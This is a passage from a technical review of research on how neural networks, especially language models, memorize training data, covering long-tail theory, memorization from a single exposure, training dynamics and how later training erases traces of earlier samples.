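Storing a CIFAR-100 label, which is one of 100 classes, takes about 6.6 bits, while storing an uncompressed image takes about 25,000. A classifier could memorize every label without storing any of the images, so Feldman's theorem doesn't explain why a network would retain a whole sample.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that some tasks also require memorizing irrelevant details of the training data. In one such task, each subpopulation fixes a small set of features, the rest are random, and the learner must identify which subpopulation a new sample belongs to. For example, the samples could be black-and-white pictures of 10,000 pixels, with 400 pixels fixed by the subpopulation and the other 9,600 random. Two pictures from the same subpopulation then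 agree on about 5,200 pixels and two unrelated ones on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. A learner with one picture from each subpopulation can therefore recognize other members by comparing all the pixels.

The learner could do this with 400 pixels per subpopulation, but it can't tell which ones matter from a single picture. If it kept a random 1,000 pixels instead, related pictures would agree on about 520 of them and unrelated ones on about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so it would often confuse the two. To be accurate, it has to store much of the picture, and 96% of what it stores is noise. Brown and colleagues proved that any learner close to the best accuracy on such a task must retain a constant fraction of all the information in its training data, most of it irrelevant.

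Their second task imitates language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own string of d random bits, each sample shows the string up to a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. Since a new sample may stop anywhere, any bit may be needed. For a single sample without noise, the bound is roughly

stored bits ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

Here (d + 1)/2 is the average length of a training sample in bits, ε is how much the learner's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the learner has to store about 430 of the roughly 500 bits in an average sample. As its error rate approaches the minimum, the amount it has to store approaches the entire sample.

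These theorems measure the information in a model but don't show that anyone can extract it. For the picture-like task, however, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data and recovered an average of over 97% of the singletons' bits just by querying the models.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so learning about one kind of bird never helps with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for images and language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The proofs also depend on a shortage of data. With 1,000 equally common subpopulations, about 370 would appear exactly once in 1,000 samples, but probably none would appear exactly once in 10,000 samples.

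### How more samples reduce the need

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how the requirement changes when the learner has several samples from a subpopulation. Their method starts from how little one member reveals about another. If each bit a model stores about its training samples gives it at most ρ bits about a new member, and labelling that member correctly takes roughly one bit, then the model must store at least about 1/ρ bits. The excess memorization is what remains after subtracting the information these bits give about the subpopulation itself, so it concerns only the particular samples.

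When each sample has d features and k samples come from the same subpopulation, the minimum excess is on the order of d/k if the subpopulation is a bell-shaped cloud of points. If the subpopulation fixes a few features and leaves the others random, as in the picture example, the minimum is on the order of d/2²ᵏ. Increasing k from 1 to 4 cuts the minimum by a factor of 4 in the first case and 64 in the second. Simple algorithms come within logarithmic factors of both minimums.

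The second requirement falls so fast because each new picture helps to identify the relevant pixels. If two members of a subpopulation differ at some pixel, that pixel cannot be one of the 400. A second picture therefore rules out about half of the irrelevant pixels, while an exact duplicate rules out none. This is why more samples of the same kind can reduce the need for memorization. Repeating one sample only makes it easier to extract.

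A task can require memorization for reasons other than long tails. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) studied problems in which the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. They measured how much a model reveals about which samples were in its training data. If the model's error exceeds the minimum by ε, the least it can reveal grows as 1/ε² in one setting and 1/ε in another, so halving the excess error can quadruple that amount. In some of these problems, an attacker can identify a significant fraction of the training samples.

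Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, found that memorization can help or harm even within one family of problems, linear models with more weights than samples. Under some conditions, the best predictor must fit its training data more closely than the noise would justify, while under others such close fitting is harmful. The thresholds between these cases depend on the amount of noise and on what the learner can assume about the true weights beforehand.

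### Do real data meet the premises?

Feldman's evidence for long tails comes mainly from datasets with human-labelled subpopulations. In SUN, a collection of photographs for object detection, a few kinds of object and viewpoint are common and most are rary, and datasets with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels show the same pattern. But the theory depends on the subpopulations that a network's own representation of the data distinguishes. These may not match human categories, and nobody can read their frequencies directly from a dataset. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the proofs apply to typical datasets.

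Arpit and colleagues took their results on dropout and random labels as evidence that networks can learn without memorizing. Feldman replied that nearly all the networks in their experiments fitted their correctly labelled training data almost perfectly, but had test accuracies of at most 78%. The gap between training and test accuracy equals average memorization, so these networks were still memorizing a great deal.

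Results with differential privacy fit the theory better. In one set of 2017 experiments that Feldman cites, training with differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Better training methods could close part of such gaps, so the theory may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

The third premise, that nothing else in the data predicts the label of a rare sample, is the most likely to fail. Bayat and colleagues illustrate this with a task of telling cows from camels, in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Their classifier first learned the majority pattern, which corresponds to the background. If the images contained no details unique to each one, it then had to learn to recognize the animals to get the exceptions right. If they did contain such details, it memorized the exceptions and never learned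 to recognize the animals, so it failed on new cows on sand. Memorization therefore harmed the same kind of rare case that it helps in Feldman's model.

Bayat and colleagues developed a training method that counteracts this by giving more weight to samples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. Feldman's bound concerns average accuracy on test data with the same mix of subpopulations as the training data, and ordinary training did better by that measure.

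### What this explains about language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu argue that texts with similar meanings form clusters in a model's internal representation, and that many of these clusters are rare. A phone number that appears on one web page may belong to a helpline and appear on many later pages, or belong to a private person and never appear again. A model that learns both kinds of number will predict new text slightly better than one that learns neither.

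This theory does not fit most verbatim copying, because it is about samples with no very similar samples in the data, while the texts that models reproduce most readily have many copies. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized text into types. One type, recitation, covers sequences with more than five copies, and the paper's example from the Bible occurs 175 times.

Language models also don't seem to need to recite whole training passages to be accurate, since deduplication and the Goldfish loss both sharply reduced such copying with little effect on average performance. The averages might not reveal losses on rare facts, though, and a model can retain a fact without being able to recite the passage it came from.

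Large language models could not follow Feldman's optimal strategy because their training data far exceed the storage capacity implied by the measurements of Morris and colleagues. They have to leave out most of what is unique in the data, including much that would improve their predictions. The long-tail theory does not predict which rare samples they will memorize.

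## Whether language models memorize text they saw only once

GPT-2 can reproduce strings that came from a single document in its training data, but the ones found by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) were repeated within their documents. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, they generated a large amount of text and checked suspicious passages against the original dataset. One passage was a string of 87 random-looking characters, which no model could guess, from a web page that contained it ten times. The other strings of this kind occurred even more often within their documents, in one case 311 times. Another page listed web addresses, many of them repeatedly. The largest GPT-2 model could complete the addresses that occurred 33 times or more on that page, but not those that occurred 17 times or fewer.

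A text found in only one document may occur several times in it, and a text that occurs only once in the data may be presented to the model several times. The number of presentations is the number of occurrences multiplied by the number of passes through the data (epochs). A string that occurs ten times on one page is presented ten times per epoch, and a string that occurs once is presented four times if training runs for four epochs. Occurrences close together probably count for less than separate copies, because after the first one the model can predict the others by copying from the preceding text, which leaves little loss to correct.

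The long-tail theory gives a reason why a model should memorize text when the data contains nothing closely similar, but it doesn't show that a model can do so after seeing the text once. Few experiments test that case, and most of the evidence concerns text with a handful of copies.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth and colleagues sorted the sequences that the Pythia models had memorized from a deduplicated version of the Pile. They counted a sequence as memorized if it passed Biderman and colleagues' test, in which the model is given 32 tokens and must produce exactly the next 32.

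*Recitation* covers sequences with more than five copies in the data. *Reconstruction* covers sequences that follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or numbers that count upward. *Recollection* covers sequences that have at most five copies and follow no such pattern.

| Pythia model | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Number recollected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 18,468 |
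| 1 billion | 85.0% | 4.8% | 10.2% | 105,163 |
| 6.9 billion | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% | 210,314 |
| 12 billion | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 249,733 |

The last row is based on the published counts, which do not match the percentages printed beside them (84.6, 4.1 and 11.3). The largest model recited about four times as many sequences as the smallest and recollected more than 13 times as many. It still recollected only about one in 600 of its 146 million training sequences.

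Text counts as "recollected" if it has at most five copies in the training data, so the models may have seen it more than once. All the published examples occur between two and five times, including verses from the Gospel of Luke, a passage of child custody law, and lines of code that count upward in a pattern the detector missed. The Pythia models also trained on about 300 billion tokens from a deduplicated dataset of about 207 billion, so they saw part of it twice. The limit of five copies is also arbitrary, since limits of one or ten worked about as well for predicting which sequences the models memorized.

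Near-copies could explain much of this category, because a Bible verse exists in many translations and a model can piece a passage together from altered versions (the "mosaic memory" described earlier). Prashanth and colleagues considered variants of common texts and found that rare sequences with many near-matches were no more likely to be memorized than others, and sometimes less likely. But they looked for near-matches by comparing the first 32 tokens. If several passages share an opening and then differ slightly, the model may have learned all of them and still pick the wrong continuation, so the test doesn't rule out that near-copies help memorization.

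The models memorized rare sequences more often when the opening was hard to predict, the continuation was easy to predict, and no token was rare. An unusual opening probably works as a label, like the document numbers that Tirumala and colleagues put in front of passages. An easy continuation leaves the model less to store.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, also found that models memorize mostly orderly text. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each domain of several models' training data. Code, mathematics and other highly structured text made up 74% of what the 12-billion-weight Pythia model had memorized, and free prose 8.6%. Some memorized sequences consisted of infrequent tokens. But token frequency is a poor guide to how many times a model saw a sequence, because a passage of rare words may have hundreds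 of copies in the training data while a passage of common words has only one.

### Planting a text and training on it once

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argued that memorization from a single exposure is mostly an illusion. They examined passages that Pythia can complete even though an exact search finds them only once in the Pile. Most were predictable because they followed templates, varied slightly from common passages, or continued a pattern already visible in the prompt.

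Huang and colleagues also inserted new passages into the data and continued training from saved Pythia checkpoints. The models needed a substantial number of repetitions to memorize a passage word for word. In a separate test of single exposure, the researchers used 16 passages of 224 tokens under conditions that favoured memorization. The learning rate was about twice the rate at that point in the original training, and each batch held only 32 sequences, so an inserted passage made up a thirty-second of its batch. In Pythia's original training, where a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a 224-token passage would make up about one part in 9,400. The researchers concluded that after seeing a passage once in real training, the model would be able to recite even less of it than in their test.

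However, sixteen passages are too few to detect rare memorization. If one passage in a thousand could be memorized from one presentation, a random sample of 16 would contain no such passage 98% of the time. Pythia's recollected sequences are about that rare, so both findings could be true.

von Arx and Dieudonné had 2,810 book excerpts for each number of presentations, which makes their test much more sensitive. They gave models with 3 billion weights 100 tokens of an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least 0.1%. They too found that memorization needed repetition, and they expected larger models to need less of it. Their criterion is demanding. It requires a (geometric) average probability of about 0.8 per token, while greedy decoding can succeed with probabilities just above 0.5.

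A single copy of a text has a detectable effect on a model, as the *Hubble* experiment showed with test questions. When Zhang and Emami changed the training objective to reward confident predictions more strongly, naturally unique passages also became easier to predict. That suggests changing the objective can increase memorization of unique text, but ordinary training doesn't include this change.

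### Why a rare text might survive later training

If a model does learn a rare text, it then has to keep it through thousands of steps on other data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied what each training step does to a text that the model ends up memorizing. A step moves the weights by the sum of several updates. Each sequence in the batch contributes one, and weight decay contributes another. The effect of any one of them on the loss for a text x is

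change in loss on x = − sensitivity × update size × alignment

*Sensitivity* is how strongly the loss on x changes when the weights move. *Update size* is how far the update moves the weights. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the loss on x fastest. At an alignment of 1, the update moves the weights exactly in that direction. At 0 it leaves the loss on x unchanged, and at negative values it raises the loss.

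The researchers compared four groups of 32 sequences: recited ones, recollected ones, and two control groups of sequences that the finished model could not complete, one with more than five copies and one with at most five. They left out code and repeating patterns. Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all the groups, but alignment did not. These are the results for the model with 1 billion weights:

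| Sequences | Alignment with an update on the same text | Alignment with updates on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Around 0 |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Around 0 |

Training on other text therefore keeps damaging the model's memory of recited sequences, and repairing that memory takes more copies of them. The same training does little damage to the model's memory of recollected sequences.

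How long a model remembers a passage it saw once can depend on whether later training steps consistently raise the passage's loss or move it up and down at random. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one presentation lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and that each later step on other text changes it by 0.0001. If every change is an increase, the gain is gone after 3,000 steps unless the model sees another copy. If increases and decreases are equally likely and independent, they mostly cancel. The typical net change after 100,000 steps is then 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.03 nats, so even if it is an increase, about nine tenths of the gain remains.

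But a lack of interference can't be the whole explanation, because updates on other text hardly affected the control sequences either. The recollected group differed from the controls in responding more strongly to its own updates, 0.25 against 0.18. A rare text would need a response strong enough for the model to learn it and little enough interference for the model to keep it. The way Eichin and colleagues chose the sequences also favours this result, because a rare text that later training had erased would not have been extractable at the end and so could not have entered the recollected group.

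The timing raises another doubt. The average loss on the recollected sequences separated from that on the controls by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Eichin and colleagues take this as a sign of early memorization. But a text that occurs at most five times, at random places in the data, had at most about a one-in-twenty chance of having appeared by then, so the model had probably trained on no more than one or two of the 32. Most of the early difference must come from something other than copies of the sequences themselves, perhaps simpler wording or near-copies elsewhere. The memorized sequences also responded more strongly to their own updates from the start of training, which again suggests that they were easier to learn.

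Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates because Pythia's developers did not save the state of the training algorithm. At each checkpoint, they added the chosen sequences to a batch of other training text and calculated the update that would have followed. They had to leave out momentum, the part of an update carried over from earlier ones.

As a check, the researchers tried to predict from a single checkpoint which sequences the finished model would memorize. Using only the loss at step 10,000, they predicted correctly for 84.4% of the 128 sequences. Adding the quantities from their formula raised this to 90.6%, or eight more sequences. The improvement was larger in the 6.9-billion-weight model, from 77.3% to 88.3%. The interference explanation is plausible and fits these tests, but the samples are small.

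### What one pass of fine-tuning leaves behind

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tested whether they could tell from a model, before fine-tuning it, which texts it would memorize. They fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50. They excluded every sequence that the model could complete before fine-tuning.

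Pythia 1.4B memorized 0.015% of ordinary web pages and 4.59% of emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public. For each sequence, the researchers then calculated six features from the model as it was before fine-tuning:

- how far a standard compression program shrinks the text
- the model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds the text
- how much the loss varies from token to token
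- the length of the gradient
- how far one gradient step on the text lowers its loss, in nats
- the same drop as a share of the starting loss

A classifier was trained on these six features from one fine-tuning run to identify which sequences the model memorized. For Pythia, it reached an AUC between 0.900 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. Compression alone did much worse, while the gradient-based features did nearly as well as all six on most datasets. Memorization thus depends partly on how readily a model can learn a text, which fits the stronger response that Eichin and colleagues found in memorized sequences.

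Borkar and colleagues distinguished four ways in which a memorized sequence had started out. Some had a very low loss, below 0.1 nats per token, before fine-tuning. The rest had a higher starting loss, which one gradient step lowered faster than, about as much as, or more slowly than it did for other texts with a similar starting loss. The shares for Pythia 1.4B were:

| Fine-tuning data | Memorized | Low start | Faster drop | Moderate drop | Slower drop |
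|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.015% | 23% | 39% | 31% | 7% |
| Old books (PG-19) | 0.053% | 14% | 56% | 25% | 5% |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 0.31% | 20% | 61% | 16% | 3% |
| Code (The Stack) | 2.56% | 18% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 4.09% | 6% | 28% | 45% | 21% |
| Emails (Enron) | 4.59% | 16% | 57% | 23% | 4% |

These memorization rates include text that the model saw more than once, because a text with copies in the fine-tuning data is repeated within a single epoch. Borkar and colleagues removed exact copies and near-duplicates from the classifier's data but not from the fine-tuning data, so a sequence could appear once in the classifier's data after the model had trained on a hundred copies of it. They found that nearly all the non-memorized sequences were unique, while memorized ones often had copies.

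Shorter overlaps show the same thing. The researchers counted how many times any eight-token run from a continuation occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. A 50-token continuation contains 43 such runs, so one exact copy elsewhere adds 43 to the count. For Pythia, the median memorized sequence had at least this much overlap in every dataset and for all four starting patterns. For mathematics texts with a faster drop, the median count was about 4,700 among memorized sequences and 35 among non-memorized ones. Common phrases also add to these counts, so a count of 43 doesn't prove that a full copy exists.

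Some texts were also familiar from pretraining. Web pages that started with a low loss had a median of 40,800 matches in the Pile, compared with 3 for those whose loss dropped more slowly. Excluding sequences that the model could already complete still left those it could almost complete, and fine-tuning may have had to correct only a few tokens in some of them.

The experiment shows that a model can memorize a text within one pass, and that such memorization is predictable, but it doesn't show how many texts the model memorized after seeing them only once. The model memorized about 150 in a million ordinary web pages. Some of those had copies or near-copies, so this rate is a rough upper limit on how often the model memorized such pages from a single presentation.

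### How often copied output occurs once

One can also take the text that models produce and count how often it occurs in their training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) generated 10,000 texts in each of several settings, ranging from no prompt to the first 50 tokens of a training document. They searched each model's full training data for matches of at least 50 tokens with the output, then counted how often the first 50 tokens of each output's longest match occurred in that data.

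The last two columns below give the range across the prompt settings. The average number of passes is the number of tokens a model trained on divided by the size of the dataset.

| Model and training data | Average passes | Median occurrences | Share occurring once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, on openly licensed English text | About 4 | 10 to 28 | 14–20% |
| DFM Decoder, on Danish text | About 3 | 4 to 5 | 19–24% |
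| OLMo 3 32B, on mostly web text | About 1 | 18 to 71 | 0–6% |

Between a seventh and a quarter of the long passages that Comma and DFM Decoder copied from their training data began with 50 tokens that occur only once in that data. This is evidence that models can memorize text without exact copies, but these two were trained on each text about three or four times on average. OLMo 3 was trained on its data about once, and hardly any of its copied output came from text that occurs only once in the data. The number of passes may explain this difference, though the models also differ in size and data. Another reason, according to Barmina and colleagues, is that OLMo 3's training data often contain several nearly identical documents side by side.

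In C4, about 93% of tokens lie outside any repeated 50-token passage. Unique text would therefore be underrepresented even if it made up 20% of the training text that a model reproduces. If other corpora are similar, a passage that occurs once is far less likely to appear in a model's output than one that is repeated.

The counts also overstate how much of the copied text is unique. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that an exact search gives only a minimum number of copies, because it misses those with different punctuation or line breaks. For the OLMo 2 models, the search index also leaves out the data from the last stage of pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk confirmed that a model can complete some texts even after every exact occurrence has been removed from its data. Finding one copy therefore doesn't show that the model learned the text from that copy.

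Cooper and colleagues compared continuations of 10 and 50 tokens and found that ordinary predictability matters less for the longer ones. The Pythia test used 32 tokens, so predictable text probably accounts for some of the recollected sequences. The 50-token matches in OLMo 3's output are harder to attribute to predictability.

Barmina and colleagues prompted OLMo 3 with the openings of training documents, and about 900 of the 10,000 outputs contained a long copied stretch. Only about 1% of those stretches, or roughly nine, began with 50 tokens that occur once in the training data, and some of the nine may have near-copies there. None of these studies clearly shows that a language model can recite an ordinary passage after seeing it once in pretraining. They don't rule it out either, and it is well established that a single copy can leave weaker traces.

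Larger models may more often memorize text they saw only once. The recollected share of Pythia's memorized text roughly tripled between the smallest and the largest model. In Borkar and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a tenfold increase in model size multiplied the memorization rate by 2.5 for chatbot conversations and by 6.8 for web pages, where memorization was rarest. To measure such rare memorization directly, researchers would have to plant many unique passages in the training data. If a model memorizes one in 10,000 passages after seeing each once, they would need to plant about 30,000 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one memorized passage.

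## How later training erases traces of earlier samples

A model may learn something from a text it sees once, then train for tens of thousands more steps on other text. Early samples might leave lasting traces, because they shape the network before it has learned much and all later learning builds on the result. Or later updates might overwrite those traces.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, tested these two expectations on images, speech and text. By their definition, a training algorithm forgets a sample if, k steps after last using it, a chosen attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. For example, with a membership inference attack and a rate of 50%, the model has forgotten the sample once the attack does no better than a coin flip. A sample that the model never memorized counts as forgotten immediately (k = 0),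 so the researchers concentrated on samples that the model had initially memorized.

Losing the trace of a sample differs from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a whole skill when it trains on something new. A network can get worse at recognizing birds and still carry a detectable trace of one bird photograph. In one test, accuracy on planted images had stopped changing after about 20,000 steps, which made forgetting look complete, but a membership attack on the same kind of images still had a precision of about 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

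### Planting samples and withholding them

The researchers used two procedures, both of which compare a model trained with planted samples to one trained without them. In POISON, the training set includes the planted samples for a set number of steps, then the researchers remove them and continue training on the remaining data. This resembles pretraining on sensitive data and then fine-tuning on something else. In INJECT, the model trains on clean data up to a chosen step, then on the planted samples, once or several times, and then on clean data again. This resembles one pass through a very large dataset. On ImageNet, the two procedures gave similar results when both presented the planted samples the same number of times.

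| Data and model | Planted samples | Attack right after last use | Attack later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 50-layer classifier | Hard images, 10 times at epoch 50 | 100% precision | About 65% after 10 epochs (50,000 steps) |
| LibriSpeech recordings, speech recognizer | Spoken canaries, 20 times, dropped at step 50,000 | Exposure of 14.0 bits | 5.6 after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
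| C4 web text, language model with 110 million weights | Canaries of random tokens, 1 to 100 times | Exposure of up to about 2 bits | About 1 within 10,000 steps |

Precision here is the share of flagged images that were planted, when the attack wrongly flags 10% of the images that were not. At 65% precision, the attack finds about 19% of the planted images. The speech canaries became about 330 times harder to guess over the first 10,000 training steps that no longer included them.

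All three models forgot, which favours the second expectation, but the language model's result is weak evidence. An exposure of 2 bits is barely above chance, so the model had hardly memorized these canaries. All the copies were also in a single batch, so the model took one large gradient step towards a canary with 100 copies instead of a hundred separate ones.

The *Hubble* models give better evidence for text. Wei and colleagues tracked Wikipedia passages and test questions that appeared 256 times within a limited part of training. In all four such runs, memorization rose as the model saw the copies, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

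### What slows forgetting down

Repetition and difficulty had the most effect on how quickly the ImageNet classifier forgot an image. For hard images repeated ten times in training, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. For images used once, it was already below 70% after 200 steps. The classifier forgot easy and moderately hard images almost immediately.

Size made little difference to forgetting among image classifiers with 18 to 101 layers, except that the largest retained hard images longer. Jagielski and colleagues suspected that even the smallest had more capacity than it needed. In the Pythia language models, however, Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay and training on other text interfered less with recited sequences when the model was larger. The interference was concentrated in the lower layers, those nearest the input.

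Samples inserted early did not fade most slowly, which is evidence against early samples having a special formative influence. On ImageNet, images inserted at epoch 20 faded sooner than images inserted later, and between epochs 40 and 80 the timing made little difference. In the language model, canaries inserted 10% and 50% of the way through training faded similarly. Speech canaries lasted longer when the researchers removed them from training later, but those canaries had also been presented more times.

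At epoch 60, the ImageNet training program cut the learning rate to a tenth. Traces of images inserted just before the cut lasted much longer, because the updates from those images were ten times as large as the ones that followed. Traces of images inserted just after the cut faded unusually fast for about two epochs, perhaps because the network was temporarily unstable. Changing the learning rate for the whole run had little effect, because it scaled a sample's update and later updates by the same factor.

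### Why random data hide a trace

To explain the results, Jagielski and colleagues analysed a much simpler task, estimating the average of a bell-shaped distribution. The model is a single estimate θ, and each gradient step moves it towards a randomly drawn sample x:

new θ = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

Suppose two training runs start from the same θ and differ only in their first sample, which is v in one and −v in the other. After that step, their estimates differ by 4ηv. Each later step shrinks this difference by a factor of 1 − 2η. The later random samples also move each estimate, and an attacker who doesn't know those samples cannot distinguish their effect from that of v.

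In a made-up case, η is 0.01, the true average is 0 and v lies five standard deviations from it. Differences and spreads are in standard deviations of the data:

| Further steps | Expected difference between the runs | Random spread of each run | Accuracy of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.020 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.163 | 0.058 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.073 | 0.094 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 55% |

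The researchers proved a general limit for any learning rate between 0 and ½. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart the possible outcomes of the two runs are, which in turn limits how well any attack can do. In one dimension, for data with standard deviation σ, the limit is

divergence of order 2 after k steps ≤ (4/k) × (v/σ)²

So a sample's trace fades as training goes on, and an unusual sample's takes longer to fade. This is consistent with the results for hard images, although a network's loss is far more complicated than the one considered here.

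If the attacker knows every later sample and its position in the order, they can replay both runs and compare the results with the real model. The difference of 0.027 is still there after 100 steps, and no randomness hides it. A step on the same sample never makes two different estimates equal, so in exact arithmetic the trace never disappears.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this attack on a simple classifier trained on small pictures of clothing in a fixed order. The attack identified samples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy even after 95 more epochs, and they attributed the remaining 3% to unavoidable randomness in the graphics processors. When the attacker did not know the data and their order, the attack weakened steadily. A developer might know both, but an outsider almost never would. Some apparent forgetting therefore reflects the attacker's ignorance of the rest of the training run.

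The shrinking difference between the two runs shows that the trace itself can also weaken. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyses this in a simplified network in which only one set of weights changes. As training continues, the score of the correct next token in a memorized sample falls by an amount that depends on the number of further steps and on how similarly other samples activate the network's neurons.

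### An outlier that k-means keeps for ever

The first expectation is still correct for some learning algorithms. Jagielski and colleagues constructed an example with k-means, which sorts points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, then moving each centre to the average of its points.

The data form three clumps on a line, around −1, 0.03 and 1, but the algorithm can use only two groups, so it has to group the middle clump with one of its neighbours. The first batch contains ten points from each outer clump and, in half the cases, a single point from the middle clump, at −0.01. The second batch contains 100 points from each clump.

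Without the extra point, the two centres settle near −1 and 1, with the boundary between them at 0. Most of the middle clump then joins the right-hand group. When the extra point is present, it joins the left-hand group because it is slightly closer to −1, and it pulls that centre to about −0.91. The boundary moves to 0.045, so most of the middle clump lands on its left, and the left-hand centre shifts further towards the clump. Both outcomes are stable, and more data of the same kind only reinforce whichever grouping came first. In 200 trials, an attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the extra point had been present.

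A neural network's loss also has many separate low points, so an early sample could in principle steer training towards one of them. Jagielski and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments, but they note that their attacks did not use the path that training had taken. With a better attack, researchers might find that traces of early samples last longer than they seem to.

### How fast newly learned facts fade

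In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a new fact remained after each training step. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of invented things, such as "the fortieth government of Mars", and inserted them into the training data as they continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Some descriptions appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, some ten times in different wordings, and some only once. The researchers tracked the log-probability that the model gave to the final words of sentences based on each description.

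This log-probability jumped shortly after each presentation and then sank. The researchers calculated how much of the total gain was left t steps after the last peak:

share retained = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first presentation) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first presentation)

The share fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of t. It fell by about as much between 10 and 100 steps as between 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows down.

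Gains from identical copies faded somewhat faster than gains from reworded ones. For sentences taken word for word from the description, the slope was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with reworded ones at a checkpoint halfway through the experiment's range. The gap was smaller at the latest checkpoint. This need not contradict the finding that repetition slows forgetting, because the two studies made different comparisons. Jagielski and colleagues compared many presentations with few and measured how long an attack's success took to fall below a fixed level, which takes longer from a higher starting point. Chang and colleagues compared ten identical presentations with ten reworded ones and measured the share of the gain lost. Identical copies produced larger gains at first, but by step 2,000 the two groups were about level.

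The latest checkpoint also forgot identical copies more slowly than earlier checkpoints did. This difference disappeared when all the checkpoints trained at the same constant learning rate, so it came from the learning rate and not from the model's longer prior training.

Chang and colleagues extended the line to zero to estimate how long a model takes to lose the whole gain. They call the corresponding interval between presentations the learnability threshold. If presentations of a fact are further apart than this, its gains never accumulate, however long training lasts, which would help explain why models know little about obscure subjects. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened the estimated time to lose the whole gain by a factor of dozens.

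The threshold holds only if the line continues beyond the measurements. *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) summarizes a finding by Tirumala and colleagues that forgetting levels off at a baseline set mainly by model size. If some of the gain never fades, even widely spaced presentations could add up. Chang and colleagues also did not test when a fact becomes probable enough for the model to generate it.

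### Latent memories

A text can also seem forgotten and then return. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed sequences that two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, had apparently seen only once, early in training. They kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their length. They gave each checkpoint 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to make the model's next 64 tokens match the original.

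Between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of Pythia's training, the average number of edits showed no trend. The number for individual sequences fluctuated, falling about as often as it rose. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call these sequences latent memories.

To test whether the memory was already in the weights at step 10,000, researchers added a small random number to every weight, repeated this 200 times, and kept the output closest to the original sequence. The altered models reproduced latent sequences about as well as the unaltered model did at step 19,000. The same method did not recover sequences the model had never memorized or had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness also failed to recover the latent sequences. The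 researchers concluded that later training acts on these memories like random noise, which hides them and uncovers them again without erasing them.

The flat average is consistent with the other experiments. Most of these sequences were not memorized at either of the first two checkpoints, so there was little to forget. If forgetting is fastest at first, much of it would also have happened before step 10,000.

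The model probably did not see every latent sequence only once. Two published examples are an automated message from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system and a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Such texts usually exist in many versions, which the researchers' search for exact 30-token matches could have missed. At a later checkpoint, the model's version of the chat message included a command for joining the channel that is absent from the original, and the model had probably learned it from another version. Some sequences may have reappeared because later training included something very similar.

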